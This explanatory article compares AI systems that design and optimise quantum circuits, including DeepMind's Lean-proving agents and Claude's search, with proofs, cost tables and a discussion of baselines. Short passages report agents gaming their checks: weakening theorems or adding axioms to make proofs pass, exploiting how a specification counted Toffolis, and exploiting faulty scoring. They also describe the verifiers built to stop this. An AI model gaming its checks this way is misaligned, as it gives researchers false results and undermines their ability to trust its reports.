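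## DeepMind's later agents, which prove their circuits correct

Random tests work for Claude's circuits and the contest's only because an ordinary computer can simulate them one bit string at a time. Khattar and colleagues estimate that for general circuits, checking becomes intractable above roughly 40 qubits. In November 2026, Shirobokov and colleagues at Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaTensor-Quantum, published a search method that avoids this limit. Their agents write circuits in Lean and must prove that each one works and how many resources it needs. These proofs cover the whole circuit, down to individual gates, whereas Claude's Lean proof covered only the mathematics of divsteps.

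The agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 models, according to DeepMind's announcement (quoted in らぼまる, *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表*, 2026). DeepMind has released the Lean library, the problem specifications and the circuits the agents proved correct.

### What a Lean theorem about a circuit asserts

The basic statement is a Hoare triple, which consists of a condition before the program runs, the program, and a condition that must hold afterwards. Take the circuit that flips t when a, b and c all hold 1. It uses a scratch qubit s and three Toffolis. The first condition is that s holds 0. The second is that s holds 0 again and t has flipped exactly when abc is 1. The proof works backwards from the end:

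1. The last Toffoli flips s if ab is 1. For s to end at 0, it must equal ab just before this gate.
2. The middle Toffoli flips t if s and c are both 1. Since s equals ab at that point, this is the required flip, so t must still have its original value before the gate.
3. The first Toffoli flips s if ab is 1. For s to equal ab afterwards, it must start at 0.

The last requirement is the condition the theorem assumes, so the proof is complete. Without the final Toffoli, the same reasoning would require s to equal ab at the start. This is false when a and b are both 1, so that circuit cannot be proved correct.

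For superpositions, the library replaces true-or-false conditions with probabilities. On every yes-or-no measurement, the circuit's output must give "yes" at least as often as the ideal output would. The same holds when the answers are swapped, so the probabilities must match exactly, and a stray phase would violate this. The theorem also covers rare inputs that a random sample would miss.

A second theorem gives the number of T gates. At four T gates per Toffoli, the example uses 12, or 8 if it clears s by measurement. Where later gates depend on a measurement result, the library uses the count for the outcome that needs the most T gates.

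The agents write these proofs. *QEDIA* (2026), which describes another Lean tool for quantum programs, notes that such proofs typically take substantial manual effort.

### From a specification to a shared record

A researcher first writes a specification, a Lean file that states the two theorems and leaves blanks for the circuit, the number of ancillas, the cost and the proofs. The researcher then launches a team of agents with general instructions to lower the cost but no suggestions for how to do it. A team can be a single agent or several specialists who divide up circuit design, error analysis and proof writing. The agents can run simulations and numerical searches, and they use Lean's error messages to revise circuits or proofs that fail.

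An agent could also make a proof pass by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or adding an axiom, so a separate verifier checks every submission against a frozen copy of the specification. It rejects any submission that uses axioms other than Lean's standard ones or still contains blanks.

Successful circuits go into a wiki, where other teams can use them as starting points. A new circuit normally has to lower the cost by at least 5 per cent, so that teams don't keep adapting to tiny updates. The wiki also holds partial proofs and notes on failed ideas. One note proved that a shortcut couldn't work, which stopped two proposals from other teams.

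Every four hours, the teams meet in an online forum to criticize one another's ideas and propose new ones. Claims made there don't count until someone proves them. In the photochemistry task, the largest single improvement was a 34 per cent cut, which one team proposed at one of these meetings and another team refined and proved.

Shirobokov and colleagues traced the origin of each improvement in the three scientific simulations. On average, 61 per cent of the reduction came from ideas within a team, 24 per cent from conferences and 15 per cent from the wiki. The share from other teams ranged from 13 per cent for fusion to 63 per cent for cytochrome P450. These figures don't show how far a team would have got by itself, since it might have found the same ideas later.

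### How strong the 290-fold reduction is

The largest reduction is for arcsin, which Claude's circuit for linear equations must also compute. For 25-bit inputs between −1 and 1, the number of T gates multiplied by the number of qubits falls from about 108 million to 369,800.

The baseline is a 2018 design by Häner, Roetteler and Svore. Its 110,144 Toffolis include 75,536 for the square root it uses near 1. The total is a lower bound because it leaves out some registers and the steps that join the two halves of the calculation.

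However, the baseline uses an outdated square-root circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues point out in a footnote that the newer circuit for 1/√x from Khattar and colleagues could reduce the baseline by up to a factor of three. The improvement would then still be roughly a hundredfold.

The new circuit avoids the square root by splitting the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals, which get narrower towards 1, and using a different quadratic polynomial on each. A finite number of intervals is enough because the closest input below 1 is 2⁻²³ away. The circuit looks up the polynomial's three coefficients, adds the first to the output, then erases that coefficient and reuses its qubits for parts of the other two.

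The agents achieved most of the reduction without formal proof. They first searched with the same kind of fast test Claude used and found a circuit with 4,884 T gates and 102 qubits, about 217 times better than the baseline. They then switched to Lean and reached 4,152 T gates, the 260-fold reduction mentioned earlier. That circuit would also have passed the fast test.

Only the last step, which lowered the total by another 11 per cent to 3,698 T gates, needed operations that the fast test can't handle. Each coefficient bit is a sum of products of other bits. The earlier circuit calculates each product with a separate AND, using four T gates. The new circuit puts the coefficient qubit in a superposition, writes the products into its phase with T gates, and uses interference to turn the phase back into a bit. For r products, this takes 2r + 2 T gates instead of 4r, so seven products take 16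 instead of 28.

### Simulations of fusion, light and a drug enzyme

Formal proof matters more for the three scientific simulations, which need hundreds or thousands of qubits and can't be tested this way as a whole. The table compares each new circuit with its baseline.

| Calculation | Qubits, before and after | T gates, before and after | Reduction in their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | 245, 100 | 440,576, 3,698 | 290 times |
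| Fusion, average run | 5,650, 4,338 | 959 billion, 106 billion | 11.8 times |
| Photochemistry | 6,198, 6,033 | 804 billion, 100 billion | 8.2 times |
| Cytochrome P450 | 481, 333 | 2.26 billion, 1.31 billion | 2.5 times |

The abstract rounds the fusion and photochemistry figures to 11 and 8. Another part of the paper gives 10.9 and 8.1, apparently from slightly earlier circuits.

The fusion task simulates a fast alpha particle passing through hydrogen fuel, with 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons, to calculate how quickly the fuel absorbs the particle's energy. That rate helps determine whether the fuel ignites. The number of simulation steps depends on how strong the interactions could be in any state the qubits can represent. In the baseline, those states include impossible ones with many electrons crowded onto one point.

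Physics allows at most two electrons at a point, one of each spin. The agents used this limit to reduce the number of steps. For each electron at a nearby point, the circuit multiplies the amplitude by i in one branch and by −i in another. With n electrons there, the average of the two branches is

$$\frac{i^n+(-i)^n}{2}=\cos\frac{\pi n}{2}$$

For zero, one and two electrons, this gives 1, 0 and −1, falling by the same amount with each electron, as the interaction requires. For three or more, it gives the wrong answer, but the magnitude never exceeds 1, so impossible states no longer increase the number of steps the circuit needs. The number of steps fell by a factor of 12.8, although each step uses 42 per cent more T gates.

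The photochemistry task simulates a molecule with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons for one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. One of the main savings comes from avoiding multiplication when calculating 1/r, which determines the electric force between particles a distance r apart. The circuit scales r² to a number u between 0 and 1 and compares it with three random numbers, held in superposition. If k of them are smaller than u, the circuit looks up value k from four stored values, numbered 0 to 3. When u is 0.5, the four values have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The probabilities change with u, and the weighted average of the four values is a cubic polynomial in u that closely approximates 1/r.

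The cytochrome P450 calculation estimates the energies of several closely spaced states of a short-lived form of the enzyme. Its circuit repeatedly needs rotation angles from a table, and the baseline loads them into 247 qubits. The agents' circuit instead assigns a qubit to each pair of table entries and marks the chosen pair. It can then read most of the angle data with Clifford gates. Earlier researchers had found a simpler version slightly worse than the baseline and suggested combining it with ordinary binary numbering, which the agents did successfully.

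These baselines are stronger than the one for arcsin. Before comparing their results, Shirobokov and colleagues applied later improvements from the literature to two of the published designs. For P450, this roughly halved the published resource estimate. Compared with the original estimates, the new P450 circuit would be about 5 times better instead of 2.5, and the photochemistry circuit would be 11 times better instead of 8.

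### Parallel search, where only queries count

The remaining result is for a parallel version of Grover's algorithm and is measured in expected rounds of queries. Grover's algorithm searches a list of N items for marked ones in a number of queries that grows with √N, and the parallel version can make several queries in each round. Gates outside the queries aren't counted, so the result can't be compared with a reduction in T gates.

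The agents improved on the best published method whenever the search had at least two marked items and could make at least two queries at once. For finding any one marked item, the improvement was at most a factor of 1.22. For finding all of them, the abstract reports a factor of up to 1.4 and the discussion up to 2.57, a difference probably explained by the agents finding better methods later. Some of the gains came from combining published techniques. Others came from linking the queries through shared superpositions, whereas the competing earlier methods had kept the queries separate.

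### What the proofs leave out

A proof can't establish that the researchers specified the right problem. For P450, a specification that covered only the lowest energy would have accepted a circuit that had no gates and always returned a number close to the known answer. The researchers therefore required the same circuit to work for every energy state within a certain range. In other cases, agents exploited how a specification counted Toffolis, and people had to revise the specification.

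The specification also determines which savings are available. The fusion circuit only has to work for states that obey the two-electron limit. The photochemistry circuit has to be correct even for impossible states, because the baseline circuit was too. For P450, the researchers fixed the mathematical description of the molecule, which ruled out the kind of change to it that produced other recent improvements.

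A proved circuit may not be ready to run. The photochemistry circuit contains more than three million rotations. The Lean proof shows that suitable angles and gate sequences exist and gives an upper bound on the T-count, but nobody has calculated the angles or sequences yet. The same is true of the circuit's baseline. The theorems on resource use also leave out error correction, the physical arrangement of qubits and the movement of data between them. For the fusion and photochemistry simulations, they exclude preparing the initial state and reading out the result as well.

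Shirobokov and colleagues expect the first error-corrected machines to fall far short of what these simulations need. Those machines may manage about a million operations, while the P450 circuit has 1,300 times as many T gates and an average fusion run has about 100,000 times as many. The full fusion calculation takes 500 runs. Early machines will probably also be more limited in qubits than in gates, so the researchers suggest weighting the two differently. All three simulations use fewer qubits and fewer gates than their baselines, so they would still count as improvements, but by different factors.

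The paper doesn't test its method on AlphaTensor-Quantum's benchmarks or Claude's tasks. It mentions AlphaTensor-Quantum only in passing, as a success of traditional machine learning in "small-scale circuit synthesis". It cites the work of Gu and colleagues and of Khattar and colleagues as evidence that agents can already use fast tests to find compact arithmetic circuits. It adds that this approach has produced a related arcsin circuit, apparently Claude's, for a narrower range of inputs.

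## How far the systems can be compared

No published test appears to have run Claude's search and AlphaTensor-Quantum on the same circuit. Two other studies compare language models with specialized optimizers, but on different problems.

Crichigno and Flammia had agents built on Claude models design fermion-to-qubit encodings, which translate the behaviour of particles such as electrons into operations on qubits. The score adds up how many qubits those operations involve, so lower is better. On square lattices, the agents' encodings scored 15 to 23 per cent lower than the published results of an optimizer made for this problem.

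Much of that lead came from a weak baseline. On the largest lattice, with 225 sites, the agents reached 10,749 and the published optimizer about 14,000. But a standard encoding, scored by the same evaluator, reached 12,020 without any agent. The agents improved on that encoding by 11 per cent, compared with 23 per cent over the published optimizer.

The other comparison is on circuits of T-like gates. Feris, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Quantum Operators with Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to find circuits for given four-qubit operations. With up to 80 attempts per operation, it solved 99.4 per cent of 2,000 test cases, more than a simulated-annealing program and earlier reinforcement-learning systems, although the reinforcement-learning figures came from other papers. But this model was itself a specialized optimizer, trained on almost 14 million circuits.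 It also takes each operation as a table with 4ⁿ rows for n qubits, or 256 for four qubits and over a million for ten.

### The systems side by side

| | FastTODD | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Claude's search | DeepMind's Lean agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Exact operation, apart from Clifford gates | Exact operation, apart from Clifford gates | Plain-language specification, some failures allowed | Formal specification, with stated error limits |
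| Searched | Changes to a list of T gates | New lists of T gates | Programs that build circuits | Programs and their proofs |
| Score | T-count | T-count, with or without gadgets | Toffolis × peak qubits | Usually T gates × qubits |
| Large example | 1,536 qubits, 1 million T gates | 72 qubits, unsplit | 935 qubits, 4 million Toffolis | 6,033 qubits, 100 billion T gates |
| Guarantee | Exact by construction | Exact by construction | Random tests | Computer-checked proof |
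| Training for the task | None | One network per application | None | None |
| Computing | One computer, up to a day | About 3,600 TPUs, hours to days | About 53 hours for point addition | Parallel teams of Gemini 4 agents |
| Human preparation | Starting circuit, rules | Starting circuit, gadget patterns | Specification, evaluator, occasional requests | Specification, Lean library, general instructions |

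The systems differ in how closely a circuit must match the intended operation. Claude saved gates by stopping after 533 rounds, although a few inputs need more. FastTODD and AlphaTensor-Quantum can't save gates this way because their circuits must perform the same operation as the original on every input. DeepMind's agents can use approximations, but they have to prove that the error stays within a limit. For the fusion circuit, that limit is 0.01 for every physically allowed state of the electrons.

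Searching over programs differs from searching over lists of T gates, each of which describes one circuit of one size. A program can describe a whole family of circuits, and changing one of its loops changes every gate the loop produces.

**Score.** Ruiz and colleagues consider extra ancillas a minor problem because a circuit can reuse them, while Claude's score penalizes any that raise the peak qubit count. Giving AlphaTensor-Quantum a new goal means changing its reward and training it again. A language-model agent may need only a new evaluator and prompt, as *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) notes about its own search. That search designs Clifford circuits, which all have a T-count of zero, so AlphaTensor-Quantum's score would rate them all the same. Crichigno and Flammia report each metric separately because a combined score can lead a search to improve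 one metric by worsening another.

FastTODD could read a circuit with a million T gates but removed only about one per cent of them in a day, so the size of circuit a system can read doesn't show how well it can optimize that circuit.

**Guarantee.** The limit that a random test puts on a circuit's failure rate depends on the confidence required. With 95 per cent confidence, a circuit that passes Claude's test with exactly 20 failures has a true failure rate below about 0.029 per cent. Khattar and colleagues use a much stricter standard, which allows only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being wrong. By that standard, the same result shows only that the rate is below about 0.15 per cent.

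**Training and computing.** AlphaTensor-Quantum spent eight hours on the Cuccaro adders using 3,600 TPUs, or about 29,000 TPU-hours. Claude's 53 hours are elapsed time and don't account for how many sessions and subagents ran at once. They also exclude Claude's original training, which served many other purposes.

**Human preparation.** AlphaTensor-Quantum needs a complete starting circuit, while Claude needs a reliable evaluator, which can be hard to write. Crichigno and Flammia had an agent build the evaluators for three problems and tested them before the search began. Two of the three first versions had faults, including one that left out parts of the physical model it was supposed to score.

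### Could AlphaTensor-Quantum have found the inversion circuit?

Gu and colleagues write that automated optimizers can typically produce only variations on the circuit they start with. If that applies to AlphaTensor-Quantum, it couldn't have found Claude's circuit for modular inversion, because nobody had a comparable circuit to give it. Claude's circuit is also far too big for AlphaTensor-Quantum to handle.

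The size limit is the weaker part of this argument. Computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of qubits, so one training step at 935 qubits would take around 18 minutes and a million steps about 35 years, even without ancillas for the Hadamard gates. But faster hardware would shorten the training time, and the program can split a large circuit into blocks.

The other limit, which would remain on any hardware, is that AlphaTensor-Quantum preserves the signature tensor. This tensor often records how a circuit calculates its answer as well as what the answer is. For example, a small circuit that flips t when a, b and c are all 1 can first store a AND b in an ancilla. Another circuit can store b AND c instead and give the same result. The two have different tensors because the Hadamard gates around the ancilla become extra qubits in the tensor, and these link the ancilla to different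 pairs of inputs. AlphaTensor-Quantum can therefore never turn one circuit into the other.

Neither of those two circuits is better, but Euclid's algorithm and divsteps also differ in their choice of intermediate values. A search that starts with the tensor of a Euclidean inversion circuit can't switch to divsteps.

AlphaTensor-Quantum couldn't derive Claude's circuit from a divstep circuit that records every branch. Claude's circuit erases some of that record by calculating past branches from the current numbers, using a formula that works only if the calculation started correctly, with the ancillas at zero. AlphaTensor-Quantum can't use such a formula because it has to preserve the operation for every possible state of those qubits, including states that never occur.

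There is evidence that AlphaTensor-Quantum can do more than refine a given design. Starting from schoolbook multiplication in finite fields, it found a method like Karatsuba's. Starting from Cuccaro's adder, it matched the Toffoli count of Gidney's without being given information about measurement-based uncomputation. The multipliers are an exception to Khattar and colleagues' statement that automated optimizers work on small pieces "rather than changing the algorithm".

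These discoveries were possible because the savings were already present in the starting tensors. In finite-field multiplication, every output bit is a sum of products of two input bits, and no product feeds into another, so schoolbook multiplication and Karatsuba's method are two ways to break down the same tensor. In the adders, the gates that compute and erase an AND have the same two controls, so the starting tensor also contained that saving. Modular inversion is different because each of its hundreds of rounds depends on the results of the one before.

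The argument therefore holds for the published version of AlphaTensor-Quantum and the starting circuits available in October 2026. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning couldn't discover such a circuit. A trained system that wrote programs and had an evaluator that allowed rare failures would face neither limit.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

AlphaTensor-Quantum's multiplier for GF(2¹⁰) uses 30 qubits. With gadgets, its T-count fell from 200 to 92, or from 100 Toffolis to 46 at two T gates per Toffoli. Multiplying these Toffoli counts by the 30 qubits gives products of 3,000 and 1,380, a reduction by a factor of 2.2.

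The 935-qubit point-addition circuit is already expressed in Toffoli gates, so both results can go into one table. A factor below 1 means the new circuit is worse than the baseline.

| | Multiplier, against schoolbook | Point addition, against Luo and colleagues | Point addition, against Schrottenloher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toffolis | 100 → 46 | 70 million → 4.0 million | 1.9 million → 4.0 million |
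| Qubits | 30 → 30 | 835 → 935 | 1,446 → 935 |
| Reduction in Toffolis | 2.2 times | 17 times | 0.5 times |
| Reduction in cost product | 2.2 times | 16 times | 0.7 times |

Claude's result for the same circuit looks much better than AlphaTensor-Quantum's against one baseline and much worse against the other. The choice of baseline also affects the comparison for the multiplier. AlphaTensor-Quantum's 196 T gates are a reduction by a factor of only 1.6 from FastTODD's 315 when neither system uses gadgets.

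The tasks also leave different amounts of room for improvement. The best known multiplier of this size has 33 Toffolis, so matching it would give only a factor of 3 over the schoolbook method. A factor of 17 would require a circuit with six Toffolis or fewer.

Comparing each result with a good human design doesn't settle how the systems compare either. AlphaTensor-Quantum's multiplier has 39 per cent more Toffolis than the mathematicians' construction, and Claude's circuit has a 36 per cent higher cost product than Schrottenloher's. These figures are similar, but the problems differ greatly in size, and Claude's figure would be much larger if its circuit were compared with the open contest's best.

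A fair test would give both systems the same function to implement and score their circuits the same way. The GF(2¹⁰) multiplier would be convenient because it has only about a million pairs of inputs, so the evaluator could try them all. Khattar and colleagues report that their simulator processes 60 billion instructions per second on one processor core. At that speed, it could check a 1,000-gate multiplier on every pair in well under a second.

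### Using an exact optimizer on an agent's circuit

An agent could choose the overall algorithm, and a specialized optimizer could then reduce the T-count of its parts. Replacing a part with an exact equivalent wouldn't change how often the circuit fails, so the earlier test results would still apply. If that part repeats in every round, the same replacement could be used hundreds of times.

No one seems to have published an attempt to run AlphaTensor-Quantum or FastTODD on one of Claude's circuits. The closest example is the arcsin circuit by Shirobokov and colleagues, where the final stage in Lean cut the gates in the coefficient lookup by a third and the total cost by 11 per cent. But the same kind of agents did both stages, without a separate T-count optimizer.

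Participants in the open contest also applied standard compiler techniques to circuits that agents had written. Long and colleagues list two of these, constant propagation and dead-code elimination, among the main methods. Constant propagation simplifies gates using values known in advance. If one control of a Toffoli is always 1, a CNOT can replace the Toffoli, and if a control is always 0, the gate can be removed. Dead-code elimination removes gates whose results are never used.

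The possible gain from a T-count optimizer on Claude's circuits is uncertain, for three reasons:

- Well-designed arithmetic may leave it little to remove. When AlphaTensor-Quantum worked on good human designs for chemistry and similar tasks, it matched their T-counts but didn't lower them.
- The optimizer has to take gadgets into account. Without them, it can reduce two separate Toffolis from 14 T gates to 13, but the same two Toffolis need only eight with gadgets.
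- Replacing Hadamard gates adds ancillas. In the 935-qubit circuit, an extra qubit at the peak has to save about 4,285 Toffolis to improve the score. If the optimized part ran once in each of the 533 rounds and reused the same ancilla, it would have to save at least eight or nine Toffolis per round.

Testing the result might also require a different evaluator, because Claude's evaluator tracks only a plus or minus sign. Khattar and colleagues' simulator stores a precise angle for each test run, so it could follow the phase changes that T gates make. But it couldn't simulate the ancillas that replace Hadamards, because they stay in superposition. Blocks with these ancillas would need an algebraic check, such as comparing tensors.

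Zen and colleagues suggest a similar combination for AlphaTensor-Quantum, in which a network trained on many circuits would work alongside conventional optimizers. Each could then improve circuits on which the other had stalled.

### How much credit belongs to the model

Claude's results came from a model, a search loop and an evaluator working together. To measure their separate effects, researchers would have to change one and keep the others the same (an ablation). For instance, they could run the same loop with a weaker model, or give Claude the same number of attempts without any earlier designs to build on. The accounts of the experiment by Antipov and 林 describe only the complete system, so the best available evidence on these separate effects comes from other projects.

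Feris and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They kept the model's design the same and changed only the amount of training. The share of test cases solved in a single attempt rose from 23 per cent with 145,000 training circuits to 71 per cent with 9.2 million, and further training on longer circuits raised it to 88 per cent. Giving the same trained model more attempts then reduced failures from 12 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Both the model and the search mattered, but the extra attempts helped only because a program could measure exactly how close each one was to the target.

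Macarone-Palmieri and Lo Franco studied parts of the loop, such as reusing high-scoring circuits and restarting from the best one. They aimed to create strong entanglement with a fixed number of gates, so their results may not apply to arithmetic circuits, which a single wrong gate can make useless.

Work on AlphaTensor-Quantum suggests that how people set up a problem can matter more than the learning method. Zen and colleagues' general agents did best on random circuits with both synthetic examples and play, but did best on the three standard circuits with synthetic examples alone. Khoruzhii and colleagues' algebraic search matched many of AlphaTensor-Quantum's results without a neural network. Much of the credit for those results therefore belongs to the human-developed mathematical description of the circuits.

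The evaluator's speed affects how many ideas the agents can try. Khattar and colleagues can test a decoder on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds on one processor core, which allows 576 full tests a day. The evaluator's accuracy matters even more, because an agent will readily exploit an error in the scoring. For example, Crichigno and Flammia's first checker was faulty, and a search using it could have produced a false twofold improvement just by skipping uncomputation.

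Building on earlier designs also helped. In Crichigno and Flammia's encoding task, the best result on the largest lattice came from a chain of six submissions, each adding one idea to the code before it. Later agents had no memory of earlier sessions, so they relied on the program and its notes for those ideas. The result doesn't show whether one agent with the same total budget would have done as well.

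*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* attributes its success to frontier models combined with tools and suitable feedback. That plausibly describes Claude's search too. The evaluator couldn't have proposed a formula for recovering past branches, and Claude's early rules, which worked only on small examples, show why its ideas needed testing.

### What the systems knew beforehand

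AlphaTensor-Quantum was not trained on papers about multiplication. Its gadget patterns and the special game for multipliers contained some information about Toffoli gates but none about splitting numbers in half, as Karatsuba's method does, so its Karatsuba-like circuits are good evidence of rediscovery.

The same circuits from Claude would be much weaker evidence, because Karatsuba's method is in many textbooks. Several ideas in Claude's designs were also public, including the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, divsteps and the general idea of recovering past choices. The formula that recovers branches in divsteps is the best candidate for a new idea.

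Whether an idea came from a textbook matters when judging how well a system can discover something by itself, but not to someone who only needs a smaller circuit. For that person, a general model's broad knowledge is a practical advantage, because the model can try a decoder from coding theory or an inversion method from cryptography without anyone supplying it.

One way to test this is with functions that nobody has written about, such as random sums of products of bits, so that neither system could recall an answer from the literature. AlphaTensor-Quantum already trains on artificial problems of this kind. But such a test would favour AlphaTensor-Quantum's narrow search and leave out much of Claude's work on the inversion task, where it recognized that an algorithm from another field might be useful and worked out how to make it reversible.
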